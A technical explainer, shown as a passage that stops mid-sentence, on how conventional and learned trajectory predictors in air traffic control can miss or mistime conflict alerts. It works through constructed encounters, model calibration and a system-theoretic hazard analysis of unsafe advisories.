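# Unsafe advisories from learned conflict detection and trajectory prediction in air traffic control

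## Conflict detection in air traffic control and the terms of the hazard analysis

Conflict detection means finding pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless somebody acts. Controllers do this by scanning a display of positions, heights and speeds, with help from software. A trajectory predictor estimates where each aircraft will be over the next few minutes, and a conflict probe compares the estimates and warns about any pair on course to pass too close. Conventional tools calculate the estimates from equations of flight, the flight plan and a wind forecast. Learned tools derive some or all of each estimate from models fitted to recorded traffic. Either kind can fail to warn, warn too late, or give so many false warnings that controllers stop taking it seriously.

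System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers in a design and tracing them to their causes. It covers broken parts and cases where every part works as specified but two aircraft still come too close to each other.

### Separation and the people who provide it

The rules define "too close" by separation minima, the smallest distances allowed between two aircraft. *Separation Standards* (2025), from SKYbrary, an online aviation safety encyclopedia, lists the minima of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, as 5 nautical miles (about 9.3 km) horizontally under radar or similar surveillance and 1,000 feet vertically. National authorities may lower the horizontal minimum to 3 nautical miles where surveillance is good enough. Above 29,000 feet the vertical minimum doubles, except in airspace with reduced vertical minima,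 where most airliners cruise. The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also uses 5 miles for most en-route traffic, but its *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 10 miles at 60,000 feet and above.

Two aircraft are separated if either their horizontal or their vertical distance meets its minimum. For example, Airservices Australia's *separation standards* require 1,000 feet of vertical spacing only when aircraft lack the required horizontal spacing. Separation is lost when both distances are below their minima at the same time, and a conflict is a predicted loss of separation.

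En-route controllers usually work in pairs, each pair responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* describes how the two divide the work, with neither outranking the other. The planning controller looks ahead for problems and agrees with neighbouring sectors on the level and point at which each flight will enter and leave. The tactical (or "executive") controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are permissions to fly a given route or to climb or descend to a given level.

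A worked example in the same article shows how much of this depends on climb performance. A flight enters at flight level 320 (FL 320, or 32,000 feet on a standard pressure setting), and its crew wants to climb to FL 400. Another aircraft already holds FL 400 and leaves the sector at the same point, so the planning controller chooses FL 380. A third aircraft will cross at FL 360, so the tactical controller is advised to clear the climb only to FL 340 for now. A few minutes later, the tactical controller sees that the flight is climbing fast enough to get above the crossing aircraft in time, checks with the pilot, and clears it to FL 380. The first plan was cautious because nobody on the ground could yet tell how fast the aircraft would climb.

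An invented encounter with round numbers isolates that difficulty. Aircraft A is passing FL 250 with a clearance to climb to FL 370. Aircraft B is cruising at FL 350. Their tracks cross at a right angle. Each is 75 nautical miles from the crossing point and covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, so both get there in ten minutes. They will be less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally for just under a minute, starting about nine and a half minutes from now. If A climbs at 1,350 feet a minute, it levels off in just under nine minutes and passes 2,000 feet above B. At 1,000 feet a minute, it goes through B's level exactly at the crossing. The aircraft lose separation at any steady climb rate between about 860 and 1,150 feet a minute, but not at faster or slower rates.

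### The layers that keep aircraft apart

In the first stage, planning, flow managers and planning controllers work hours or minutes ahead. They use schedules, flight plans and agreements between sectors to keep traffic within each sector's capacity. Flow-planning tools such as the FAA's SMART system support this stage and are not conflict probes.

The conflict probe checks individual pairs of aircraft. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) gives its horizon as up to 20 minutes. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the American probe uses each flight's current plan, forecast winds, aircraft performance characteristics and surveillance tracks. A note in the same chapter, reproduced in *Section 1. ERAM*, states that the "current plan" may contain clearances that no controller has issued yet, so the probe may be testing a trajectory that the pilots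 have not been cleared to fly.

Its alerts go mainly to the planning controller. According to SKYbrary, the planner can take no action if circumstances will resolve the conflict, change the level or point at which one aircraft enters or leaves the sector, or hand the problem to the tactical controller. Some centres also give the tactical controller a separate tool that detects conflicts up to about eight minutes ahead.

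Short-term conflict alert (STCA) covers about the last two minutes. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for air navigation safety, describe it as alerting logic that runs independently of the controller's judgement. It works mainly from surveillance tracks, though it may also use flight data such as cleared levels. When an alert occurs, the controller must assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. Two minutes leaves little time for the controller to recognise the alert, choose a remedy and transmit it, for the pilot to read it back and act on it, and for the aircraft to respond.

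Airborne collision avoidance is the last layer of protection. Equipment on each aircraft interrogates the transponders of others nearby and, well under a minute before a possible collision, issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. Once the pilots respond and report the manoeuvre, ICAO rules forbid the controller to try to change the aircraft's flight path.

All these layers add to the controller's own scan. According to SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, controllers spend a second or two on each aircraft and try to leave none unattended for more than a minute. In level flight the search for conflicts is fairly simple. The controller looks for aircraft at the same level, discards the pairs that clearly will not meet, and works out how close the rest will come. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* explains that climbs and descents are harder because the controller must check every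 level on the way and ground speed changes with height. These are also the cases where controllers would most like a predictor's help.

### How a conventional predictor works

A conventional trajectory predictor starts from the latest surveillance position and the route in the flight plan. It adds the forecast wind to the aircraft's expected airspeed to get a ground speed, and so a time at each point along the route. For climbs and descents it needs a performance model. A widely used one is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which holds generic figures for each aircraft type. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, give its equation for the rate of climb or descent:

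$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{T-\Delta T}{T}\cdot\frac{(F-D)\,V}{m\,g}\cdot f(M)$$

Here *h* is height, *F* thrust, *D* drag, *V* true airspeed, *m* mass and *g* gravitational acceleration. The product (*F* − *D*)*V* is the power left over once the engines have overcome drag. Dividing it by the aircraft's weight gives the rate of climb the aircraft would have if all the spare power went into climbing. Some of that power goes into acceleration instead, and the factor *f*(*M*), a function of the Mach number, accounts for this. The first fraction corrects for air that is warmer or colder than the standard atmosphere, whose temperature is *T*. The predictor solves the equation in small steps until the aircraft reaches its cleared level.

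Several of these quantities are unavailable to the controller's system. It generally lacks the aircraft's mass, which the airline knows, and crews may choose climb speeds and thrust settings that differ from the generic profile. An error in mass affects the climb rate in two ways, because a heavier aircraft has both more weight to lift and more drag. Suppose that in the constructed encounter drag uses up three quarters of A's thrust, and that A is 15 per cent heavier than the model assumes, which adds 5 per cent to its drag. The spare thrust then falls by 15 per cent, the weight it must lift rises by 15 per cent, and the climb rate drops by about a quarter, from 1,350 feet a minute to 1,000, which is enough to turn a comfortable crossing into a conflict.

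Pepper and colleagues measured the size of such errors using 29 days of radar data from British en-route airspace in September 2019. They computed a BADA trajectory at the start of each climb or descent in their test set and did not update it. On average, the predicted time was off by 96 seconds for the top of the climb and 112 seconds for the bottom of the descent. In the constructed encounter, a level-off about 90 seconds late is enough to lose separation.

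When Pepper and colleagues restarted the calculation from the measured height at every radar update, the average errors fell to 13 and 10 seconds. These averages somewhat overstate the improvement because they include easy predictions made shortly before the aircraft levelled off. The errors without updates do not represent any tool in service either, because the test used a generic model without temperature correction and left out the local procedures that shape descents. They do show how far a standard performance model's predictions can be from an aircraft's radar track.

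Predictors may also lack information about intent, which a better physical model cannot supply. A pilot may start a climb promptly or after a delay, or turn to avoid a storm. If the controller does not enter the change, the predictor keeps predicting movement along the old route. Learned predictors try to estimate some of the missing quantities from patterns in recorded flights.

### Correct, missed, late, false and nuisance alerts

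Most conventional conflict probes compute one trajectory per aircraft and compare the trajectories in pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* (Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy, 2025) attributes both false alarms and missed conflicts to this practice, since a single trajectory carries no information about how wrong it may be. Small changes to the constructed encounter can produce every sort of outcome.

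| Term | Meaning | In the constructed encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | A timely alert for a real conflict | A will climb at 1,000 feet a minute. The probe alerts nine minutes before the loss of separation, and the tactical controller stops A at FL 340. |
| Missed alert | No alert for a real conflict within the time in which one was required | A climbs at 1,000 feet a minute. The probe computes 1,350 and shows nothing. |
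| Late alert | An alert that leaves less time than the controller and pilots need to act normally | The probe corrects A's climb rate from radar and alerts with two and a half minutes left, as A passes FL 320. |
| False alert | An alert for a pair that would not have lost separation | A climbs at 1,350 feet a minute and will pass well above B. The probe computes 1,000 and alerts. |
| Nuisance alert | An alert that follows the tool's rules but is of no use to the controller | The conflict is real, but the tactical controller is already reaching for the microphone to stop A at FL 340. |

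The sensible baseline for "would not have lost separation" is that both aircraft continue under the clearances in force when the alert appeared. Without this baseline, every conflict that a controller solved in time would count as a false alert. A late alert is at first a missed alert, because the deadline passes before it appears.

Published figures may not be comparable, because sources define false and nuisance alerts differently. EUROCONTROL's guidelines for STCA define a false alert as one that matches no situation needing attention, such as an alert caused by a radar reflection that shows up as an aircraft. They define a nuisance alert as one that the rules correctly produce but that is operationally inappropriate. An alert for two real aircraft that would have passed 6 miles apart is false under the definition in the table, but could well be a nuisance alert under EUROCONTROL's.

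Probes also alert by design for some pairs predicted to stay separated. In the FAA glossary entry that Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict* reprints, a red alert means a predicted distance of 5 nautical miles or less, and a yellow alert means between 5 and roughly 12. The yellow band allows for uncertainty in the predictions. It catches conflicts that a strict 5-mile test would miss, but it also flags more pairs that would have passed safely. For a given predictor, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better algorithm can reduce one without increasing the other. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, reports that an STCA prototype cut the false alert rate by 15 per cent on real traffic data while keeping the genuine alerts and their warning times.

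### The steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out STPA in four steps in their handbook. The analyst first identifies losses and hazards. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths in a collision. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The first example of a hazard in the handbook's list is aircraft violating minimum separation. Two aircraft 3 miles apart at the same height will usually miss each other, but that depends partly on luck, and designers have more control over the spacing. If the predictor assumes the wrong mass, that is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and the analyst considers causes later.

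The next step is the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The handbook calls anything that issues commands a "controller", whether it is a person or a machine. This section uses "controlling element" instead, to avoid confusion with the human air traffic controller. In air traffic control, controllers send clearances to pilots, and pilots command the aircraft. Aircraft positions come back through surveillance, and pilots' read-backs come back over the radio. The conflict probe is on the return path, between the surveillance data and the controller. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists; a pilot may still mishear a clearance or have good reason to refuse it.

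Every controlling element has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it controls, including what will happen next. The model is a mental picture in a person and a set of stored values in software. In the constructed encounter, the trajectory predictor's stored mass for A is too low. Because of this error, the tactical controller sees no alert and wrongly expects A to pass above B.

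The third step lists unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because:

- nobody provides it when it is needed;
- somebody provides it when it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long, if it is the kind of action that lasts.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are complete. Each entry must state the actual context that makes the action unsafe, not what someone believes the context to be. A proper entry would read, "The tactical controller does not stop A's climb below B when A will pass through B's level within 5 nautical miles of B." Writing "when the controller wrongly thinks A will be clear" would build one cause into the entry and leave out the others.

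The last step finds those causes. A loss scenario explains either why an unsafe action occurred or why a sound one had no effect, for instance because the pilot never received it. The handbook gives four ways a faulty process model can arise: the recipient gets wrong information, misreads or ignores correct information, gets correct information late or not at all, or needs information that the design never provided.

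Older analyses number the steps of STPA differently, though the content is the same. The 2016 slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* treat hazards and the control structure as preliminaries and call the search for unsafe control actions "Step 1". Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, in all the comparisons made so far. This claim deserves some caution because they advocate the method and the handbook supports the claim mainly by citing workshop presentations. Systematic hazard analysis has been applied to conflict probes since at least 2001, when Galouzeau de Villepin used EUROCONTROL's probe as a test case in *A Safety-Centered Approach to Developing New Air Traffic Management Tools*.

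### How advice can contribute to a loss

A conflict probe's mistakes can compromise safety even though the probe gives no orders and moves no aircraft. In the constructed encounter, the probe shows no alert, and the tactical controller reasonably takes this to mean that the pair is clear. The controller leaves A's clearance to FL 370 in force, and A climbs into B's path. The unsafe control action is the controller's omission, but its cause is the missing alert. The hazard analysis therefore has to count the absence of an alert as an advisory.

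In STPA, an advisory is strictly feedback, not a control action. Leveson and Thomas point out that confusing the two rarely changes the results, because analysts will find a missing alert either when they list unsafe actions or when they look for faulty feedback. Analysts can therefore take the shortcut of listing unsafe advisories directly, each with its context. This also helps the tool's designers write requirements for its behaviour.

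Dependence on the tool grows with use. EUROCONTROL distinguishes safety nets such as STCA, which do not change how controllers work, from decision support tools, which may do so and often aim to raise capacity as well as safety. Its model policy excludes STCA from calculations of sector capacity, but no such restriction applies to a conflict probe. If a centre accepts more flights per sector because it has a probe, its controllers have less time to find the conflicts the probe misses.

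Later layers would probably help in the constructed encounter, because two minutes before the loss of separation, A's slow climb is plain in the radar data that STCA uses. But EUROCONTROL warns that STCA should not be expected to give adequate warning in every relevant situation. Leveson and Thomas also do not let an analyst remove an unsafe action from the list because a safeguard might catch it, since STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail too. The resulting list has no probabilities, so it does not distinguish a missed alert that happens once in ten years from one that happens every week. Distinguishing them requires measuring how the tool performs on real traffic.

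## How a learned predictor turns aircraft tracks into conflict alerts

A learned conflict probe collects surveillance data, cleans them and turns them into numerical inputs called features. A model fitted to recorded flights converts the features into one or more predicted trajectories for each aircraft. The probe then compares the trajectories in pairs and displays the pairs that cross a threshold. The controller sees only the displayed pairs, so an analyst tracing a missing alert has to know what each earlier step can lose.

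### Surveillance data, cleaning and features

Most learned predictors take either ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast) or Mode S radar data as input. With ADS-B, each aircraft continually broadcasts its own position, height and velocity. With Mode S radar, a ground station interrogates the aircraft's transponder, which replies with similar information. In the British data described below, this happens about every six seconds.

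Cleaning removes gaps and errors. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) starts a new flight segment whenever the callsign changes or the signal disappears for more than two minutes, and discards records with impossible heights. Some cleaning rules also delete real behaviour. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) drops every radar return from an aircraft climbing at less than 500 feet a minute, the legal minimum in British airspace. It later rejects any generated climb below that rate, so its model cannot predict an abnormally slow climb. This does no harm in the constructed encounter, because the dangerous climb rates start at about 860 feet a minute. If the two aircraft were twenty minutes from the crossing point instead of ten, the dangerous rates would run from about 440 to 560 feet a minute, and the model could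 not generate the lower half of that range.

A predictor's input features can be as simple as recent positions and velocities. FlowATC uses six numbers per time step, measured from a fixed point at San Francisco airport, so the model can learn where aircraft usually turn. Hodgkin and colleagues use 14 features, including the airline, the origin airport, the altitude range of the climb, and the forecast wind and temperature. They computed the weather features along the track each aircraft actually flew. A live system would first need a rough prediction of the track to know where to look up the weather, so it may be somewhat less accurate than in their test.

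ADS-B and radar tracks do not contain the controller's clearance. Until aircraft A levels off, its track looks the same whether it is cleared to FL 340 or FL 370. A model that uses tracks alone can only assign each level a probability, even though the cleared level is in the centre's computers.

### What the model produces

The simplest design outputs a single trajectory. A recurrent neural network processes the past positions in order, condenses them into a summary, and produces future positions one after another. Developers usually train it to minimise the squared distance between predicted and actual positions. The prediction that minimises this error is the average of all the futures that fit the observed past. If half the aircraft at some point turn left and half go straight, the average is a path between the two that no aircraft follows.

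An average can also hide a conflict. Suppose aircraft resembling A climb at rates spread evenly between 1,000 and 1,500 feet a minute. The average path passes more than 1,000 feet above B, so the probe gives no alert, although about 30 per cent of such aircraft would lose separation. As with any single-trajectory probe, the analyst cannot see how widely the possible paths varied.

Generative models produce many different futures for the same past. A variational autoencoder does this by feeding a random hidden variable into the network along with the past track. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a trajectory remains. Flow matching also starts from noise, but it learns a more direct route from the noise to the trajectory. In training, the developers take a real future *x*₁ and a noise sample *x*₀, mix them in proportion *s*, and train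 a network *u* to predict the direction from one to the other:

$$x_s=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,x_1,\qquad \text{loss}=\left\|\,u(x_s,\,s\mid\text{past})-(x_1-x_0)\right\|^2$$

To generate a trajectory, the software draws new noise and follows the learned directions from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1. FlowATC takes 20 steps to do this. Each draw gives another possible trajectory.

A plot of such samples can look convincing even when their proportions are wrong. If real aircraft turn left half the time and the samples turn left a tenth of the time, each sampled path still looks like one an aircraft would fly. Small samples can also miss rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 3 per cent chance, 20 independent samples miss it more than half the time, and even 100 miss it about one time in twenty.

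A third design keeps the equations of flight and learns corrections to them. Hodgkin and colleagues write thrust as a function of height *h*:

$$\hat T(h)=\mu(h)+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

Here *μ* is the average thrust curve for the aircraft type, the *φ*ᵢ are typical shapes of deviation from it, and the *α*ᵢ set how much of each shape to add. A similar sum gives the airspeed. The learned part of the model turns the 14 features into a probability distribution over the weights. Each sampled set of weights goes into BADA, the standard performance model, which computes a full climb. The model was compared with an earlier version that ignored the features, using 60 days of British data and ten aircraft types. Including the features improved the results by about 20 per cent on average across six measures of accuracy and spread, though some measures became worse for a few of the rarer types.

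Hodgkin and colleagues argue that this design suits en-route traffic better than a purely statistical one. The physics model can take a clearance as an explicit input and predict a manoeuvre before it begins. The argument is persuasive for the constructed encounter, where the cleared level matters and the prediction must extend ten minutes ahead.

Hodgkin and colleagues infer the learned "thrust" by solving BADA's climb equation backwards from the observed climb rate, not by measuring engine output, so any error in the assumed mass carries over into the thrust. If aircraft A is 15 per cent heavier than the standard figure, the training data record it as having weak engines. The model may still predict the climb correctly, but an analyst who inspects it to learn why A climbs slowly will find weak engines instead of extra mass.

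A classifier scores a pair of aircraft for "conflict" directly from features such as their distance, closing speed and climb rates, without predicting their trajectories. Its developers need labelled examples of conflicts, but these are rare in recorded traffic because controllers have already separated nearly all the aircraft. From the score alone, an analyst cannot tell when separation would be lost, or whether the danger comes from one aircraft's slow climb or a possible turn by the other. The training labels also depend on the separation minimum, so a centre that lowered its minimum from 5 to 3 nautical miles would have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier, whereas it could change one number in a trajectory-based probe.

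### Comparing pairs and applying the threshold

For two aircraft that hold their course and speed, the horizontal comparison has an exact solution. Let **r** be B's present position relative to A, and **v** its velocity relative to A. The time and distance of closest approach are

$$t_{\min}=-\frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf v}{|\mathbf v|^2},\qquad d_{\min}=\left|\mathbf r+\mathbf v\,t_{\min}\right|$$

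A negative time means the aircraft are already moving apart. In the constructed encounter, with distances in nautical miles and times in minutes, **r** = (75, −75) and **v** = (−7.5, 7.5). The aircraft are therefore closest after 1,125 / 112.5 = 10 minutes, when the distance between them is zero.

Height needs a separate check over the same period. The aircraft are within 5 nautical miles of each other from 9.53 to 10.47 minutes from now. If A climbs at *c* feet a minute, it is within 1,000 feet of B's level from 9,000/*c* to 11,000/*c* minutes from now. The two intervals overlap when *c* is between about 860 and 1,150, which gives the range of dangerous climb rates.

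Curved or sampled trajectories have no such formula, so the software compares positions at successive moments. The time step matters because the distance between the aircraft in the constructed encounter changes by almost 0.9 nautical miles in five seconds.

With sampled trajectories the probe can estimate the probability of a conflict as the share of sampled futures in which the aircraft lose separation:

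$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\,d_i(t)<5\ \text{NM and}\ |\Delta h_i(t)|<1000\ \text{ft at the same time } t\le H\,\right]$$

*N* is the number of sampled pairs of trajectories, *d*ᵢ and Δ*h*ᵢ are the horizontal and vertical distances in pair *i*, and *H* is the prediction horizon. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds at any moment and 0 otherwise. For A's evenly spread climb rates, the estimate would be about 0.3.

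In *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*, Figuet, Krauth and Barry applied this method to a real loss of separation. One aircraft was level at FL 310 and another was descending through that level on a converging path. Their flow-matching model generated 100 possible trajectories for each aircraft over the next 60 seconds, and they compared all 10,000 combinations. The aircraft lost separation in 8,345 of them. In 36, the aircraft came within 0.03 nautical miles and 55 feet of each other, which the researchers used as a proxy for a collision.

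The estimate of 83 per cent for an encounter that did end in a loss of separation is encouraging, but one case chosen for its outcome cannot show how often the model would give harmless pairs the same estimate. The 10,000 combinations come from only 200 trajectories, so they carry less information than 10,000 independent trials. Figuet and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.50 per cent for the collision probability, which is what 36 hits in 10,000 independent trials would give. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

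Combining every predicted trajectory of one aircraft with every predicted trajectory of the other also assumes that the trajectories are independent. But a wind forecast error can affect both aircraft, and a controller may turn one because of the other.

The probe compares the probability with a threshold to decide whether to alert. If the estimate for the constructed encounter is 0.3, a probe with a threshold of 0.2 alerts and one with a threshold of 0.5 does not. The display often reduces the result to a coloured entry in a list, and with a threshold of 0.5 the controller cannot see whether a pair that triggered no alert scored 0.01 or 0.49.

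Computing time limits how often the display can update. Petit and colleagues found that one graphics processor could refresh predictions for about 150 aircraft every three seconds with their smallest flow-matching model, using 20 samples per aircraft, but for only about 20 aircraft with their largest.

### FlowATC and the difference between accuracy and calibration

Petit and colleagues recorded ADS-B signals within 60 nautical miles of a point in San Francisco Bay for 12 days in April 2026. They cut the tracks into about 1.35 million overlapping windows of 86 positions. The model receives the first 43 positions of each window and predicts the other 43, which reach about 128 seconds ahead on average. That is roughly the horizon of short-term conflict alert and far less than the ten minutes in the constructed encounter.

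Each aircraft's windows were all placed in either the training data or the test data, so the model cannot score well by memorising a particular aircraft's flight. But the test windows come from the same 12 days as the training windows and share the same weather and runway use, so the results do not show how the model would perform in another month.

The comparison covers five predictors. The simplest projects the aircraft forward at its current velocity. The other four are learned models with about 1.5 million parameters each: a recurrent network with a single output, a variational autoencoder, a diffusion model and a flow-matching model.

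| Predictor | Average horizontal error, best of 20 samples (m) | Error at the last position, best of 20 samples (m) | Density score at the last position (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity (one path only) | 1,344 | 3,480 | – |
| Recurrent network (one path only) | 1,305 | 2,749 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 663 | 1,241 | 31.7 |
| Diffusion | 460 | 828 | 18.9 |
| Flow matching | 391 | 686 | 18.1 |

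The first two columns of figures use best-of-*K* error. The model generates *K* trajectories, and the evaluator keeps the one closest to the path the aircraft flew. This measures whether any of the samples is close to the real path, but it gives the generative models 20 attempts and the others only one. With a single sample, flow matching had an average error of 1,314 metres, about the same as assuming constant velocity. A probe in service could not pick the best of 20 samples, because nobody knows which one is best until the aircraft has flown.

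A conflict probability depends on all the sampled trajectories, whereas best-of-20 error measures only the one closest to the truth. A model that places one trajectory correctly and scatters the other 19 at random has the same best-of-20 error as a model that clusters all 20 around the truth, yet the two would give very different conflict probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, outcomes to which it assigns a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time.

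The density score comes closer to measuring this. Petit and colleagues draw 50 samples, smooth them into a probability map, and take the negative logarithm of the map's value at the aircraft's actual position. The score gets worse if the samples are too spread out, and much worse if they cluster tightly in the wrong place. The autoencoder scored 31.7 and the flow-matching model 18.1, which means that the density at the true position was, on geometric average, about 800,000 times lower on the autoencoder's map. The two models' best-of-20 errors differ by less than a factor of two.

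Accuracy can also improve while the density score worsens. Enlarging the flow-matching model from 1.5 million to 20.7 million parameters cut its average best-of-20 error from 391 to 307 metres but worsened its density score at the last position from 18.1 to 20.2.

Petit and colleagues made a more direct check by comparing sampled changes of heading with the actual ones in 2,329 passages by test aircraft through 28 places where traffic divides. The large model predicted that 32.2 per cent of aircraft would go straight on, and 32.9 per cent did. Its central 80 per cent interval was very well calibrated, containing the actual change of heading in 81 per cent of passages. But its 95 per cent interval contained it in only 92 per cent, against 96 per cent for the small model. The large model therefore slightly underestimated how often aircraft make unusual turns, which are the turns most likely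 to surprise a controller.

These calibration results concern only the horizontal plane. Petit and colleagues measured height errors separately but did not test whether the spread of predicted heights was right. They also did not run conflict detection. Their model could supply samples for estimating the probability of a conflict, but its calibration for that purpose is unknown.

Figuet and colleagues found the opposite fault in their own flow-matching model, which they trained on a month of traffic above FL 195 in Swiss airspace. They ranked each actual position among 256 sampled ones. In a calibrated model every rank is equally likely, but the actual positions fell too often near the middle, especially from side to side. The samples were therefore too widely spread horizontally, but their heights were better calibrated. The model's average prediction was still more accurate than assuming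 constant velocity, with a mean error over 60 seconds of about 220 metres compared with 320. Two models built on the same principle had opposite faults, so an analyst cannot infer a tool's calibration from the type of model it uses.

### The Turing–NATS predictors

Pepper and colleagues, who work at the Alan Turing Institute in London and at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, took another approach to the uncertain climb. Their predictor adjusts itself to each aircraft as radar returns arrive. It represents a climb or descent by two quantities, height *h* and true airspeed *V*, and advances them six seconds at a time:

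$$\begin{pmatrix}h\\V\end{pmatrix}_{k+1}=\Phi_A\begin{pmatrix}h\\V\end{pmatrix}_{k}+\Phi_B$$

*Φ*_A has four entries and *Φ*_B has two, so six numbers describe a whole climb. This is a surrogate model, meaning one that approximates a slower calculation. It closely reproduces BADA's climbs and descents for most aircraft types and runs 6.7 times faster on average.

Pepper and colleagues fitted the six numbers separately to each recorded flight in their training data, which gave them a library of ways in which each aircraft type climbs and descends. For a new flight, a method called particle filtering selects among them:

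1. The filter draws up to 400 models from the library for that aircraft type.
2. Each model predicts the next height and airspeed.
3. When the radar return arrives, the filter gives more weight to the models that came close.
4. It adjusts the models slightly towards their weighted average, with some random variation, and replaces poor ones with copies of good ones when too few carry most of the weight.
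5. It runs a sample of the surviving models forward, takes their average as the prediction, and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

In the constructed encounter, suppose a conventional predictor restarts from A's measured height at every radar return but keeps assuming a climb of 1,350 feet a minute, while A actually climbs at 1,000. With no extra margin for error, the probe first finds a conflict about four minutes before the loss of separation. A filter that also learns the climb rate could find it several minutes earlier, once a minute or two of radar data had ruled out the faster climbs. The filter could not help before A began to climb, because it would have no climb data to learn from.

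On six days of test data, the filter's average error was 5.2 seconds for the time to the top of the climb and 6.6 seconds for the time to the bottom of the descent. Pepper and colleagues report these as improvements of 46.3 and 64.7 per cent over the best benchmark. Both percentages are relative to a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, which had errors of 9.7 and 18.6 seconds. It assumed that the aircraft would keep its current smoothed rate and airspeed. For the timing of descents, however, BADA restarted at every radar return did better than the Kalman filter, with an error of 9.9 seconds. The improvement over that benchmark is about a third.

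The gains also depend on the aircraft type. The training data included 16,931 climbs by the Boeing 737-800 but only 61 by the Boeing 787-10, and for the 787-10 the simple Kalman method predicted the top of the climb slightly better than the particle filter. The particle filter also did worse on descents by the Dash 8 turboprop, even with 1,878 training descents, probably because turboprops often descend at a fixed rate, as the Kalman method assumes.

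These figures are averages over whole climbs and descents, so they do not give the error ten minutes before a crossing. Pepper and colleagues also left calibrating the filter's uncertainty range for later work. Their results support using the average prediction in a probe, but the spread would need further tests before a probe could use it to compute a conflict probability.

### Learned tools in service in late 2026

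The largest recent deployment of AI in air traffic management is for flow planning. In June, the FAA announced that Air Space Intelligence would supply SMART, a system that coordinates schedules and trajectories before departure (*MODERN SKIES*, 2026). The system went live in September and combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it covered all 22 American en-route centres by November, despite concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

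The FAA describes SMART as identifying "potential conflicts before they occur". Here, a conflict is a clash between schedules or between demand and capacity, which can happen without any two aircraft being about to lose separation. FLYING Magazine reports that human controllers remain responsible for separation. SMART's errors can still make their work harder by overloading a sector.

The learned trajectory predictors are at an earlier stage. The San Francisco, Swiss and British studies tested their models on recorded flights, and none reports a trial with controllers. NATS staff co-wrote both British studies, but those predictors were for a digital twin, a computer simulation of British en-route airspace. Operators and manufacturers can run trials without publishing them, so a centre may already use a learned predictor in its conflict probe. To judge a particular probe, an analyst needs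 the supplier to state which steps of the chain it fitted to data and what traffic that data came from.

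## Listing the unsafe advisories

An STPA of a conflict probe starts with what could go wrong in the sector, before anyone looks inside the tool. For one en-route sector, three losses cover most of what people care about:

- L-1: People die or suffer injury.
- L-2: An aircraft suffers damage.
- L-3: Flights run late or burn extra fuel.

Each hazard carries the numbers of the losses it can lead to:

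- H-1: Two controlled aircraft are closer than the separation minimum. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: An aircraft is inside airspace closed to it, such as an active firing range. [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: Aircraft fly longer routes or worse levels than the traffic requires. [L-3]

Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the state of the whole system and name no component, because a list that began with the probe would leave out all the other ways two aircraft can come too close. "The probe misses a conflict" therefore does not belong on this list. H-3 is included to account for needless alerts. If a false alert makes the controller hold an aircraft at a low level for ten minutes, the only harm may be the cost of extra fuel to the airline. Without H-3, an entry for that alert would trace to no hazard, which the handbook treats as a sign that a hazard may be missing.

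Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. H-1 becomes SC-1, which requires controlled aircraft to be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. The wording needs care even at this stage. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives the example "Aircraft must remain at least 5 nautical miles apart en route". Taken literally, that forbids one airliner from crossing 4,000 feet above another, and a probe built to satisfy it would alert for much harmless crossing traffic.

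Next, the analyst needs the control loop. The tactical controller sends clearances to the pilots, who fly the aircraft, and surveillance returns the aircraft's positions to the controllers and the tool. Because the tool's advisories go mainly to the planning controller, two people may have to accept an advisory before it changes a flight path. For a learned tool, the analyst also needs a loop above this one, because the people who choose the training data, set the alert threshold and install new versions all control how the tool behaves.

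### The constructed encounter in numbers

From here on, the constructed encounter is tighter and the two aircraft swap roles. Aircraft A is level at FL 350 (35,000 feet). Aircraft B is passing 29,000 feet in a climb to FL 390. Both fly at 450 knots (7.5 nautical miles a minute) on tracks that cross at a right angle, and both will reach the crossing point in five minutes, half the time available in the earlier encounter. The timing of an advisory therefore matters as much as its content.

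After *t* minutes each aircraft is 7.5 × |5 − *t*| nautical miles from the crossing point. Because the tracks are perpendicular, the horizontal distance between the aircraft is

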